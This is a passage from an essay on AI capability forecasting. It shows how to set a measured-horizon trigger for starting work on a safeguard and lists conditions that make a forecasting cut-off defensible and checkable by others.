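One option is to start work on a safeguard when the measured horizon reaches a trigger level, rather than on a forecast date. Suppose the safeguard takes a year to build and the capability becomes dangerous at a horizon of 64 hours. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it will grow 2.8-fold in that year, so work must begin when it reaches 23 hours. The trigger falls to 11 hours if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and to 4 hours if it doubles every 3 months. Allowing for a measurement that is too low by a factor of two would halve each trigger.

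A trigger still requires a judgement about the fastest pace worth preparing for, but it requires extrapolating only one year ahead and updates with each new measurement. If growth is slower than the assumed pace, the company loses some money by starting early. The trigger must lie within the range that the tests can measure, which is a reason to build longer tests before models solve the current ones.

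### Conditions for a defensible criterion

No cut-off is correct for every decision, but a forecaster can choose one in a way that others can check. The following conditions would make it hard to adjust the cut-off until the forecast gives a preferred date.

1. **Define the threshold first.** State the tasks, the success rate and the computing budget at which a system would count as dangerous. If the framework describes the danger only in words, explain the link to the measured scale and give that link its own range of uncertainty.
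2. **Fix the limits before fitting any curves, and derive them from measurement error.** Where a model solves nearly every long task, leave the upper limit open. Publish the limits with a date, so that nobody can widen or tighten them quietly after seeing the forecast.
3. **Publish the rejected curves.** For each form, show the fastest curve that failed, the measurement it missed and by how much. A curve that fails narrowly at one doubtful point deserves a different response from one that misses half the record.
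4. **Give the results at several cut-offs.** Half and double the chosen limits would be a reasonable minimum. Show the ready date for several cost ratios beside them, as in the table above, so that the people responsible for the decision can choose the ratio themselves. If the dates differ by more than the time needed to build the safeguard, use a trigger instead.
5. **Never read the late edge as reassurance.** The late edge depends mostly on how slow a curve the forecaster was willing to try and on S-curve ceilings that the record can't constrain.

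The last condition is easy to break, because a band from 2028 to "never" can seem to justify waiting. A company that wants to delay a safeguard should instead show that its current systems fail at the dangerous task, even with a large budget and many attempts, and should repeat the test for each new system.
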